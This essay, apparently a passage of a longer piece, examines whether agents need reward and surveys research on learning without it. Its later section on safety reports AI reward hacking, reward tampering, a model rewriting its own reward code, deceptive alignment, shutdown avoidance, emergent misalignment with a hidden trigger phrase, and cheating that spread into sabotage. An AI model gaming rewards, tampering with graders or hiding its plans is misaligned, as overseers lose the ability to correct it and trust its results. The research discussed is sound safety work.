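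The parcel robot breaks independence less obviously. Suppose that driving slowly delivers 5 parcels an hour without risk, and driving fast delivers 10 with a 10% risk of damage. The robot prefers to drive slowly because the risk of driving fast exceeds the limit. Now suppose that a coin toss decides beforehand whether the robot drives or stays parked for the hour. Driving slowly then delivers an average of 2.5 parcels. Driving fast delivers an average of 5 with a 5% risk, which the limit allows, so the robot now prefers to drive fast. The coin toss changed both options in the same way but still reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with this type of limit can break continuity as well as independence.

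The ban on extra risk of injury violates continuity. Two parcels are better than one, and one parcel is better than an injury. If a reward expressed this goal, there would be some small risk of injury at which trying for two parcels was as good as delivering one for certain. With a penalty for injury a million times the reward for a parcel, that risk is about one in a million. The ban rules out trying for the second parcel at any extra risk, however small. Many designers would accept the large penalty as an approximation, since any moving vehicle carries some risk.

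The fifth condition is Bowling and colleagues' own. When all five hold, there is a utility $u$ for histories that satisfies

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is the first step, $h$ is everything after it, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. Because $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, the first step can't turn the better of two futures into the worse one. But for someone who wants variety, pasta at lunch makes rice the better dinner, and rice at lunch makes it the worse one.

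The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. These four alone guarantee a utility for every complete history. The change in this utility at each step can serve as a reward, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A reward can therefore express the wish for variety if the agent's state includes what it had for lunch, but adding memory to the state doesn't let a reward express the other four types of goal.

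Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object most to completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes. People may have no common measure for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Someone who has to act will still choose one, but the choice may not show that they prefer it. Nor does being unable to compare the two mean finding them equally good. If they were exactly equal, adding one strawberry to the breakfast would settle the choice, and often it doesn't.

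Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also point out that the independence axiom excludes goals that are sensitive to risk. Suppose an agent values a gamble at its average payout minus three times the variance. It prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. But an even chance of 1 or 0 is worth $0.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = -0.25$, so the agent prefers a certain 0 to the gamble, even though the gamble can't leave it worse off. A defender of the reward hypothesis can fairly answer that this is a strange goal to have. Abel and his colleagues recommend knowing which goals a reward excludes and considering other ways to state goals, such as logical formulas or explicit constraints, but they don't ask researchers to give up rewards.

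### Two rooms and two buttons

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues found a much simpler goal that no ordinary reward can express. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue one, and presses one button on every visit. Its task is to press a different colour in each room. If its choice depends only on the current room, it has four possible policies, of which only red-blue and blue-red are acceptable.

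Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the rewards for pressing a button in the first and second room. An agent that starts in the first room, and always presses $x$ there and $y$ in the second, has the return

$$V(x,y) = R_1(x) + \gamma R_2(y) + \gamma^2 R_1(x) + \dots = \frac{R_1(x) + \gamma R_2(y)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The two acceptable policies together use each room's red and blue buttons once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore

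$$V(\text{red},\text{blue}) + V(\text{blue},\text{red}) = V(\text{red},\text{red}) + V(\text{blue},\text{blue})$$

If both acceptable policies are optimal with a return of $M$, the left side is $2M$. Neither policy on the right can have a return above $M$, so both must have exactly $M$. So any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or the transitions between the two states would not help.

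A reward can't even rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, because the two pairs must have the same total reward. It can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies in some other cases. If only blue-blue is unacceptable, for example, a reward of 1 for every red press ranks it last, although it also ranks red-red above the two mixed policies.

Memory solves the problem if the state includes the last button pressed and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it presses the other colour. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that alternates colours earns $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, whichever colour it starts with, and one that sticks to a single colour earns nothing. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel's group published a solution of this type in 2022. Someone still has to know what the agent should remember, and the number of possible memories can grow quickly. An agent that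 had to remember its last 20 presses could have about a million different memories.

Imitation without memory has the same difficulty. If half the demonstrators press red then blue and the other half press blue then red, a clone that sees only the current room learns to press each colour half the time, so it presses different colours in only half of its rounds. The difficulty therefore comes at least as much from the missing memory as from the reward.

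Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested how common it is for a goal to be one that no reward can express. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no reward could express, and these became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the goals people have, so the experiment doesn't show how often designers will run into the problem.

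Their algorithm finds a suitable reward efficiently or reports that none exists, but it needs a model of the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know exactly where the agent will operate.

### One number for many aims

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that agents maximise reward but deny that a single number is sufficient. They propose a separate reward for each aim. The usual way to combine aims is a weighted sum, which can miss good compromises. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies, which score 10 for speed and 0 for care, 0 for speed and 10 for care, and 4 for both. Whatever the weights, one of the extremes gets at least 5, so the compromise never wins. (Alternating between the extremes also averages 5 on both,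 so the compromise is better only if every single delivery needs some of each.)

A single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum, though. A designer could reward the lower of the two scores at the end of each delivery, and the compromise would then earn the most reward. A more practical advantage of separate rewards is that the agent can learn about each aim whatever its current priority. If the agent's owner starts to care more about speed, the agent may be able to switch policies without new training.

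Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have evolved separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain avoidance, and food is worth more to a hungry animal than to one that has just eaten. A single reward could still depend on how hungry the animal is, but they reply that such a signal would have several objectives built into it. This disagreement is about how many reward signals an agent needs, so it doesn't support the idea that an agent can learn without any.

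Silver and colleagues had suggested that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would learn to handle utensils and encourage children to make less mess. In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, objects that the robot could also destroy the utensils and the family. Glukhov argues that it must know some prohibitions in advance, because nobody can let it learn by trial and error not to kill. This is a strong objection to training household robots on one simple reward, but it doesn't refute Silver and colleagues' claim about intelligence, because a robot would need considerable ability to eliminate every source of mess.

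Glukhov also cites people who don't seem to maximise a reward. He argues that the typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, and that many criminals would earn more in legal work. But they may want something other than income, and people also misjudge their chances. Bowling and colleagues answer a similar objection, based on psychological studies of irrational choices, by distinguishing having a goal from pursuing it well.

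Glukhov anticipates the reply that innovators also seek fulfilment or recognition. He answers that once theorists can add any motive they need, nobody can identify what people are maximising. This is a fair criticism of using reward to explain behaviour, and it is also why an implicit reward reveals so little about a trained policy.

### An agent that keeps its options open

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) tries to show by counterexample that an agent can pursue goals without reward. Its Self-Preserving Agent has a simulated physiology, with internal states that it must keep within bounds. If it fails to carry out the right plans, it gets stuck in a state it can never leave, which amounts to death. The agent uses a world model to work out which goals it can reach and how reaching them would change its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence later states. It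 then picks the goals that increase its empowerment most. A battery-powered corridor robot with the same drive would return to its charger, even though no designer had assigned the charger a value.

Ringstrom's agent is a counterexample to the claim that purposeful behaviour requires a reward signal, because it calculates empowerment from its own model and never receives a score for what it did. Empowerment is still a number that the agent tries to increase, so the agent doesn't disprove the claim that purposeful behaviour involves maximising something. Survival can also be treated as a reward. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) shows how to turn the problem of staying alive into reinforcement learning with a specific reward function, but that doesn't mean Ringstrom's agent needs a reward signal.

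In a later paper, *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, Ringstrom argues that maximising reward is also insufficient for agents with open-ended lives, because their control problems are too complex. He suggests that empowerment might be especially good at generating new goals for them. A designer who wants such an agent to do a particular job still has to specify the job.

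### Sutton's case against learning without reward

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton made a stronger claim than his original hypothesis. He said that a language model trained to predict text has no goal, because predicting the next word isn't an attempt to change anything in the world. Without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so the model gets no feedback on whether it should have answered a question differently, and it can't learn from what happens next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is the one that leads to more reward.

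Patel replied that next-word prediction does have a correct answer, the word that comes next in the text. In a later essay he described such training as reinforcement learning with episodes one word long. This description is consistent with the mathematics of fine-tuning, but it doesn't answer Sutton's point, because the recorded word shows what somebody wrote, not whether writing it achieved anything. A model trained on a thousand letters of complaint can learn how people complain without learning which letters got a refund.

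Sutton's argument is weaker against agents that predict the results of actions. A person gave the robot arm a goal in the form of a photograph, and its world model had learned from recorded results of real movements. Goal-conditioned supervised learning also improves from the agent's own attempts, whether or not they reach their goals. Sutton said in the interview that an agent should learn its model of the world from everything it senses, of which reward is only a small part. His claim that there is nothing to learn from is therefore best taken to be about which actions to prefer, and a goal supplied in a form other than reward can determine that. Calling every such goal a reward would make the claim true by definition.

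He also doubted that imitation is a good foundation for later learning from experience. Patel pointed to models that first learned from text and then solved difficult mathematics problems after training with a reward. VPT's results in Minecraft also support Patel's view, because a network without prior imitation learned almost nothing from the same reward.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Sutton that animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run soon after birth, before trial and error could have taught it how, and Karpathy describes learning from text as a crude substitute for what evolution gives the zebra. Silver and colleagues similarly concede in *Reward is enough* that a newborn gazelle has to escape a lion before it has had any chance to learn. They can still attribute this knowledge to reward by treating reproductive success as evolution's reward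 signal. This uses the word "reward" more loosely than in the case of the corridor robot, since no animal receives a number for having descendants.

### What rats learn without food

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether animals need a reward to learn. They ran hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group first found food on day 11. The next day, these rats made about as few errors as those that had found food from the start.

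The third group had apparently learned the layout during the first ten days without showing it, which Tolman called latent learning. Another group stopped getting food on day 11 and began to make more errors, although the rats can hardly have forgotten the maze overnight. Reward seems to have had more effect on whether the rats used their knowledge than on whether they acquired it.

A world model with a planner behaves similarly, because it can learn the layout before it has a goal. The simple Q-learning in the corridor could not match the rats, because in a maze with 14 junctions it would need about 14 runs with food before it assigned any value to the first turn.

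The experiment doesn't exclude every kind of reward. The researchers took each rat out of the maze when it reached the end, which a rat may find pleasant, and exploring may be rewarding in itself. Rats that never found food did make somewhat fewer errors over time, which fits both explanations. But the rats clearly didn't need the food that later made their knowledge useful in order to learn the maze. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) lists the same ability among its requirements for artificial agents that learn throughout their lives. They should acquire knowledge and skills without relying on the task reward and transfer them when that reward appears.

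### Two kinds of dopamine signal

The best evidence that brains use something like reinforcement learning comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed in 1997 that the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys matches the reward prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the return the animal expects from a state. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 1. The first drop is unexpected, so the error is 1. After many trials in which a light comes on before the juice, the light raises the expected return from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now occurs at the light. The juice then causes no error, because $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. If the juice doesn't come, the error is $-1$. The neurons behaved in much the same way, firing at the unexpected juice and later at the light, and pausing when expected juice didn't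 come.

These neurons signal how far a reward differs from what the animal expected, rather than its size. Vamplew and colleagues stress this difference and argue that no known chemical or region of the brain represents one overall reward for everything an animal does. Even so, the signal resembles the one many reinforcement learning programs use, so it is hard to argue that animals learn entirely without reward.

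A study in *Nature* by Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) shows that dopamine can also drive learning independently of reward. Mice heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, tracked an action prediction error, which measures how unexpected the mouse's movement was given the sound. The signal was large for an unusual choice and shrank as the choice became a habit. It didn't depend on the value of the outcome. When the researchers manipulated this dopamine, they found that it strengthens whatever association between sound and movement the mouse has just repeated.

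This resembles behaviour cloning in which the mouse is its own demonstrator. Suppose a mouse goes right after a certain sound in 75% of trials, and after each trial a cloning step like the corridor robot's reinforces whatever the mouse did. Its tendency to go right rises by 0.25 when it goes right and falls by 0.75 when it goes left. Because it goes right three times as often, these changes cancel out on average, so repetition alone doesn't make the mouse more likely to choose the correct side.

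Greenstreet and colleagues also concluded from models and experiments that action prediction errors couldn't support reward-guided learning on their own. They worked alongside reward prediction errors, which favour the successful choice, while repetition turns that choice into a stable habit. A brain therefore has at least one teaching signal that isn't a reward, but in this task that signal depended on reward to determine which actions were worth repeating.

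### Whether imitation needs a reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as part of his research on AI safety, argues that even human imitation depends on reward. A language model's prediction of what a person would write next directly becomes its output. But a person who expects a waiter to drop a tray doesn't drop their own glass. In the brain, seeing an action is separate from performing it, so something has to make a person want to copy what they see. Byrnes attributes this to rewards, including inborn social ones such as the pleasure of resembling someone they admire. His account explains why children copy some people eagerly and ignore others.

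Silver and colleagues also speculate that reward could drive imitation. A baby has to work out how its mother's movements correspond to its own, and which of the things people do it shouldn't copy, without being given a list of her actions.

Songbirds provide some evidence for this view. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until its own song matches. Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) played disruptive sounds over certain syllables while adult finches sang. Dopamine neurons became less active after a distorted syllable, and more active when an expected distortion didn't occur. The birds seem to evaluate their own singing with the same type of dopamine signal that juice triggers in monkeys, though nobody rewards them for singing well. But this evidence concerns adult birds, and it doesn't show that memorising the song required a reward.

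People also imitate when they have no reason to. In laboratory tests, they lift a finger more slowly while watching somebody else move a different finger, even though copying hinders the task. This shows that seeing an action can influence movement without any present wish to copy it, although Byrnes could answer that past rewards built the habit.

Knowing why someone imitates also doesn't tell us how they learn. A child may copy a dancer because she admires him, but improve by comparing her steps with his. The comparison gives her an error signal about the correct movement, not a reward. Byrnes's own model of the brain allows for this kind of learning. As Vamplew and colleagues describe it, one of the model's three types of dopamine signal carries errors for supervised learning, and the other two carry reward prediction errors.

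Even if Byrnes is right about people, his argument doesn't extend to machines. A brain may need a reward to connect what it sees to what it does, but the developers of Fara-7B made that connection themselves by training the model to output the recorded clicks.

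## Whether removing reward makes an agent safer

Some researchers would give up reward even where it works, because training an agent on a score can teach it to raise the score in ways its designers did not want. An agent that only copies people or only makes predictions has no such score to raise. If that made it safer, weaker performance might be worth accepting.

### How agents exploit rewards

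In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players. This is reward hacking, as when the corridor robot shuttled between two cells for points.

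An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a game-playing agent received a reward only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned a goal that matched the reward only in training.

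Bengio and colleagues worry most about reward tampering, in which an agent takes control of whatever produces its reward. They compare the agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish and grows into a bear that can take the fish. Suppose cell 1 of the corridor has a button that writes a reward of 1 into the robot's memory at every press. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking to the charger gives a return of 0.729, while pressing the button forever gives $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If no step can give a reward above 1, no other policy does better. The reward continues only as long as nobody interferes, so a capable agent that wanted it would have a reason to hide its plans and to stop people from switching it off.

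There is little direct evidence that agents tamper with their reward. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a language model on tasks that rewarded flattery and then small acts of cheating, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. In 2026 there were also reports of reward-trained agents that targeted the programs scoring them instead of doing the task as intended.

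### Whether an agent trained on reward wants reward

The button gives the most reward, but training may never produce a robot that presses it. After four runs, the Q-learning table has 0.729 for going right from cell 1 and 0 for the untried button, so a robot that always picks the largest entry doesn't press the button. If the robot presses it once by accident, the button's entry jumps to $1 + 0.9 \times 0.729 = 1.66$. The robot then presses it again, and the entry climbs toward 10.

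In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that most reward-trained agents will resemble the robot before the accidental press. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. In policy gradient methods, reward only scales the updates. If a robot receives a reward for putting trash in a bin, the update strengthens the computations that recognise trash and move the arm, and the network does not have to represent the reward.

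Suppose this robot later becomes clever enough to understand the button. According to Turner, it will judge the button by the goals it already has. Pressing it puts no trash away and would change the robot into one that no longer puts trash away, so the robot has a reason not to press it.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people care about many other things.

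Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, where the agent doesn't plan with a world model. He allows that some other algorithm might produce reward optimizers, and he writes that he has not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. This is a large gap, since most current language agents start that way. A model that has read about tests and graders can compute something about the grader while it works. If a reward follows, the update may strengthen that computation too. Turner describes the same process in a person who eats pizza because it will feel rewarding.

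Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that every reward-trained agent has reward as its goal, but it is less reassuring about the other failures. The boat could circle in the lagoon without having its score as a goal, and the agent that ran past the coin had learned the kind of goal Turner describes, one that accompanied reward during training.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system meant to avoid these problems by estimating probabilities instead of acting. They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. Scientist AI is supposed to keep the intelligence, have no goals, and affect the world only through its answers. One part generates theories that could explain the data. Another answers questions by averaging over those theories, with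 more weight on the ones the data support.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that a language model trained only to predict text is not a safe substitute for Scientist AI, the non-agentic system it proposes. People want to stay alive, and they sometimes lie to get what they want, so a model that predicts their writing can learn to imitate both behaviors. Scientist AI therefore has to keep what people wrote separate from what is true.

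*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio set up to develop the idea, describes how the training data separates facts from claims. Measurements, the results of executed code and proven theorems are entered as facts. Nearly everything else is entered as a record of who wrote what, where and when. For example, a forecast that temperatures will rise by 1.5°C by 2035 is recorded as the fact that a certain source made that forecast, and the predictor still has to judge whether the forecast is right.

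Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the proposal into a formal argument. The predictor should approximate

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context, $P_0$ holds the probabilities assumed before seeing any data, and $D_n$ is the dataset. Put informally, the safety argument has four premises:

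1. Training scores the predictor only on how closely it approximates $P_n$. What happens after someone uses a prediction never affects training.
2. To cause the harms in question, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions.
3. Predictors that err in this way are extremely rare among all possible predictors.
4. Since training contains no signal in favour of such predictors, it could settle on one only by accident.

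From more precise versions of these premises, the paper proves an upper limit on the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor.

The first premise is there because a prediction can make itself true. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the predictor announces 5%, but a 90% chance if it announces 90%, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. Either announcement would be accurate. A predictor scored on what happens next could learn to prefer announcements that make the world easier to predict, but scoring it on a fixed dataset doesn't train that preference. The 2025 paper adds another precaution, asking the predictor what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

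The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the hardest to check. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio states it in terms of volume, saying that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small share of the space of predictors. If a harmful scheme needed 20 particular answers to be wrong, and each was wrong by chance one time in ten, the probability of all 20 would be $10^{-20}$, provided the errors were independent. But if one network in a thousand had a single flaw that made all 20 answers wrong, the probability would be at least one in a thousand. The 2026 paper gives reasons to expect agentic predictors to be rare, but the theorem assumes that they are.

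The design also includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how likely certain listed harms are with and without that answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that giving this answer leads to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by 42, an increase of 3.75 in log-odds. The system declines to answer when this increase is above a chosen threshold.

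So far the result concerns a design, and Bengio and colleagues list what the process of separating facts from claims must achieve without supplying a finished algorithm for it. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Harm is measured by $P_n$, so if the data contain no evidence of a hazard, the predictor and its guardrail will both miss it.

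### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the kind of training that the Scientist AI papers distrust, although Michael Cohen is a co-author of those papers as well. Their claim is narrower. They argue only that an advanced program trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
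2. Very few people who did would then accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.
4. A program that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, so good training is unlikely to produce it.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Imitators can fail in situations their demonstrators never faced, such as running as a million fast copies that share what they learn. Bengio and colleagues point out that these advantages could give an imitator superhuman abilities but leave it with the motives of an ordinary, flawed person.

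The argument also requires the demonstrators to be human. Fara1.5 learned from GPT-5.4 instead, and a model that learns from a reward-trained model may copy behavior that came from the reward.

Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper on six arguments that imitators could be dangerous, which they reconstruct from writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

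| Argument | How the imitator becomes dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | A part that decides what to compute seizes outside resources to predict better | Its choices have only ever affected one computation, so it has no reason to model effects beyond that |
| Cartesian demon | The imitator takes seriously the idea that alien beings broadcast its data and plant useful "mistakes" | Simpler explanations of the same data leave the beings out |
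| Simplicity of optimality | "Do this optimally" is easier to learn than "do this as a human would" | No human has ever taken over the world to be sure of finishing a task, so the data tell the two apart |
| Character destiny | The imitator continues a story in which an AI takes over | The human author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the real world |
| Rational subroutine | Imitating human planning requires a planner, which then plans to take control | The planner only has to plan as people do, and nothing carries out its plans |
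| Deceptive alignment | A hidden agent imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later | Training would wear the hidden agent away |

The reply to deceptive alignment starts with a hypothetical network in which one part predicts what a person would do and another, the hidden agent, decides whether to pass the prediction on. During training the agent must always pass it on, or the loss would rise and training would change the agent. But a part that always gives the same answer contributes nothing, so training will tend to put its parameters to better use. The agent can't prevent this, because choosing whether to pass on the prediction gives it no control over how thousands of parameters change.

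Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the architecture. If the same parameters are used for both predicting and deciding, training can't simply replace one part with a constant. They still expect the network to gradually lose its ability to decide, much as a network trained on both pictures and music would get worse at processing music once its training no longer included any. That is plausible, but nobody has built the networks this prediction is about.

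### Predicting people who have goals

A predictor can contain goal-directed reasoning even if nobody gave it a goal. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a program has to find strong moves. A commenter on a post by gwern on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, argues that a model trained only to predict recorded data is somewhat goal-directed, though less so than one trained repeatedly on its own best attempts. The predictor has to simulate people pursuing goals, but also everything else they might do.

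Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner inside an imitator only forecasts somebody's plan and doesn't carry it out. That holds for a program that only prints text. But if a developer builds an agent by connecting the output to a browser or a bank account, the agent acts on the forecast. The remaining protection is that the plan should be no more ruthless or thorough than a person's. More computing power should make a faithful imitator more accurate without making it more ambitious.

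Planners have no such limit. The robot arm that planned toward a photograph needed no reward, but if a vase stood outside the camera's view, the arm would have no reason to avoid breaking it. Stronger search would find more shortcuts that cause unseen damage like this, and for long tasks the useful steps could include gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any goal. Ringstrom's self-preserving agent pursues survival from the start. Competition can also favour harmful behaviour even if no agent receives a score.

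Bengio and colleagues accept that asking Scientist AI for plans could bring these dangers back. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out each answer, and feed the results back in. This loop would be an agent, even though its predictor had no goals. Bengio and colleagues rely on the guardrail and on laws to prevent this, so the safety of such a system no longer comes from the absence of reward.

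### Emergent misalignment

Training without reward can also change a model's character by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics or the relation between people and AI.

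The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people and advice that could injure the user. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably the fairer figure.

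The controls narrow down the cause:

- Training on secure code had no such effect, so the effect doesn't come from fine-tuning on code in general.
- Training on the same insecure code had almost no effect if the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on computer security.
- A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests accepted about 65% of them in a standard test, against about 4% for the insecure-code model, but it rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions.

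The second control is the most informative because the recorded outputs were the same flawed programs and only the apparent reason for writing them differed. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, as well as how to write it.

In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The model trained on them gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and almost never without it, so a developer who didn't know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

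GPT-4o had earlier been trained with rewards, which might have made it more susceptible to the effect. But in the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley and colleagues also report the effect in a base model, which had learned only to predict text.

Researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared models' internal activity before and after the training that made them misaligned, and found a feature that was also active on text in the voice of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment. The researchers also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

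Anthropic found a similar effect in 2025 in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. The model also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. When told that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This matches the result of the security-class control. With or without reward, the spread of misbehaviour seems to depend on what the trained behaviour implies about whoever does it.

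This is more a warning about data than a refutation of Cohen and Hutter's argument. The model accurately imitated bad examples, but a developer may not notice that the examples are bad. The judges that filtered Fara-7B's demonstrations checked whether each task had succeeded, and a similar check on code would pass a working program with a security hole.

The findings also bear on the Scientist AI theorem. Betley's model went wrong on many unrelated questions at once, apparently for a common reason, and the theorem assumes such coordination is rare. LawZero argues that its predictor would avoid this because it would learn from a harmful text only that somebody wrote it. The argument is reasonable, but nobody can test it until the software that separates facts from claims exists. LawZero agrees that its assumptions need empirical tests.

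### The price in capability

The safety argument for imitation is strongest for tasks where an agent loses little by giving up reward. A browsing agent that copies careful people can learn to stop before a purchase, as Fara-7B did from its programmed teachers, and office tasks seldom require superhuman skill. Reward matters most when an agent needs to surpass its demonstrators, as AlphaStar did in StarCraft. Even if an imitator surpassed them without reward, it would no longer be acting like any human, so Cohen and Hutter's third premise would no longer offer any protection.

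Bengio and colleagues hope to escape this trade-off, since more computation should bring their predictor closer to $P_n$, making it both more accurate and safer. They also argue that much of science needs no agent, because a predictor can work out which experiment would best separate two theories and people can carry it out. This argument doesn't extend to tasks where the machine itself has to act, such as a robot folding laundry.

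For such uses, they suggest a mixed system in which a capable agent, possibly trained with rewards, proposes actions and Scientist AI blocks the dangerous ones. This keeps the abilities that reward training adds. But they also say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could find ways around it. The developer would then need a reward-free system that understands the world as well as the best reward-trained one. Until that exists, they propose building guardrails by fine-tuning current language models, which learned from human writing and may have picked up the human tendencies that Scientist AI was meant to leave out.
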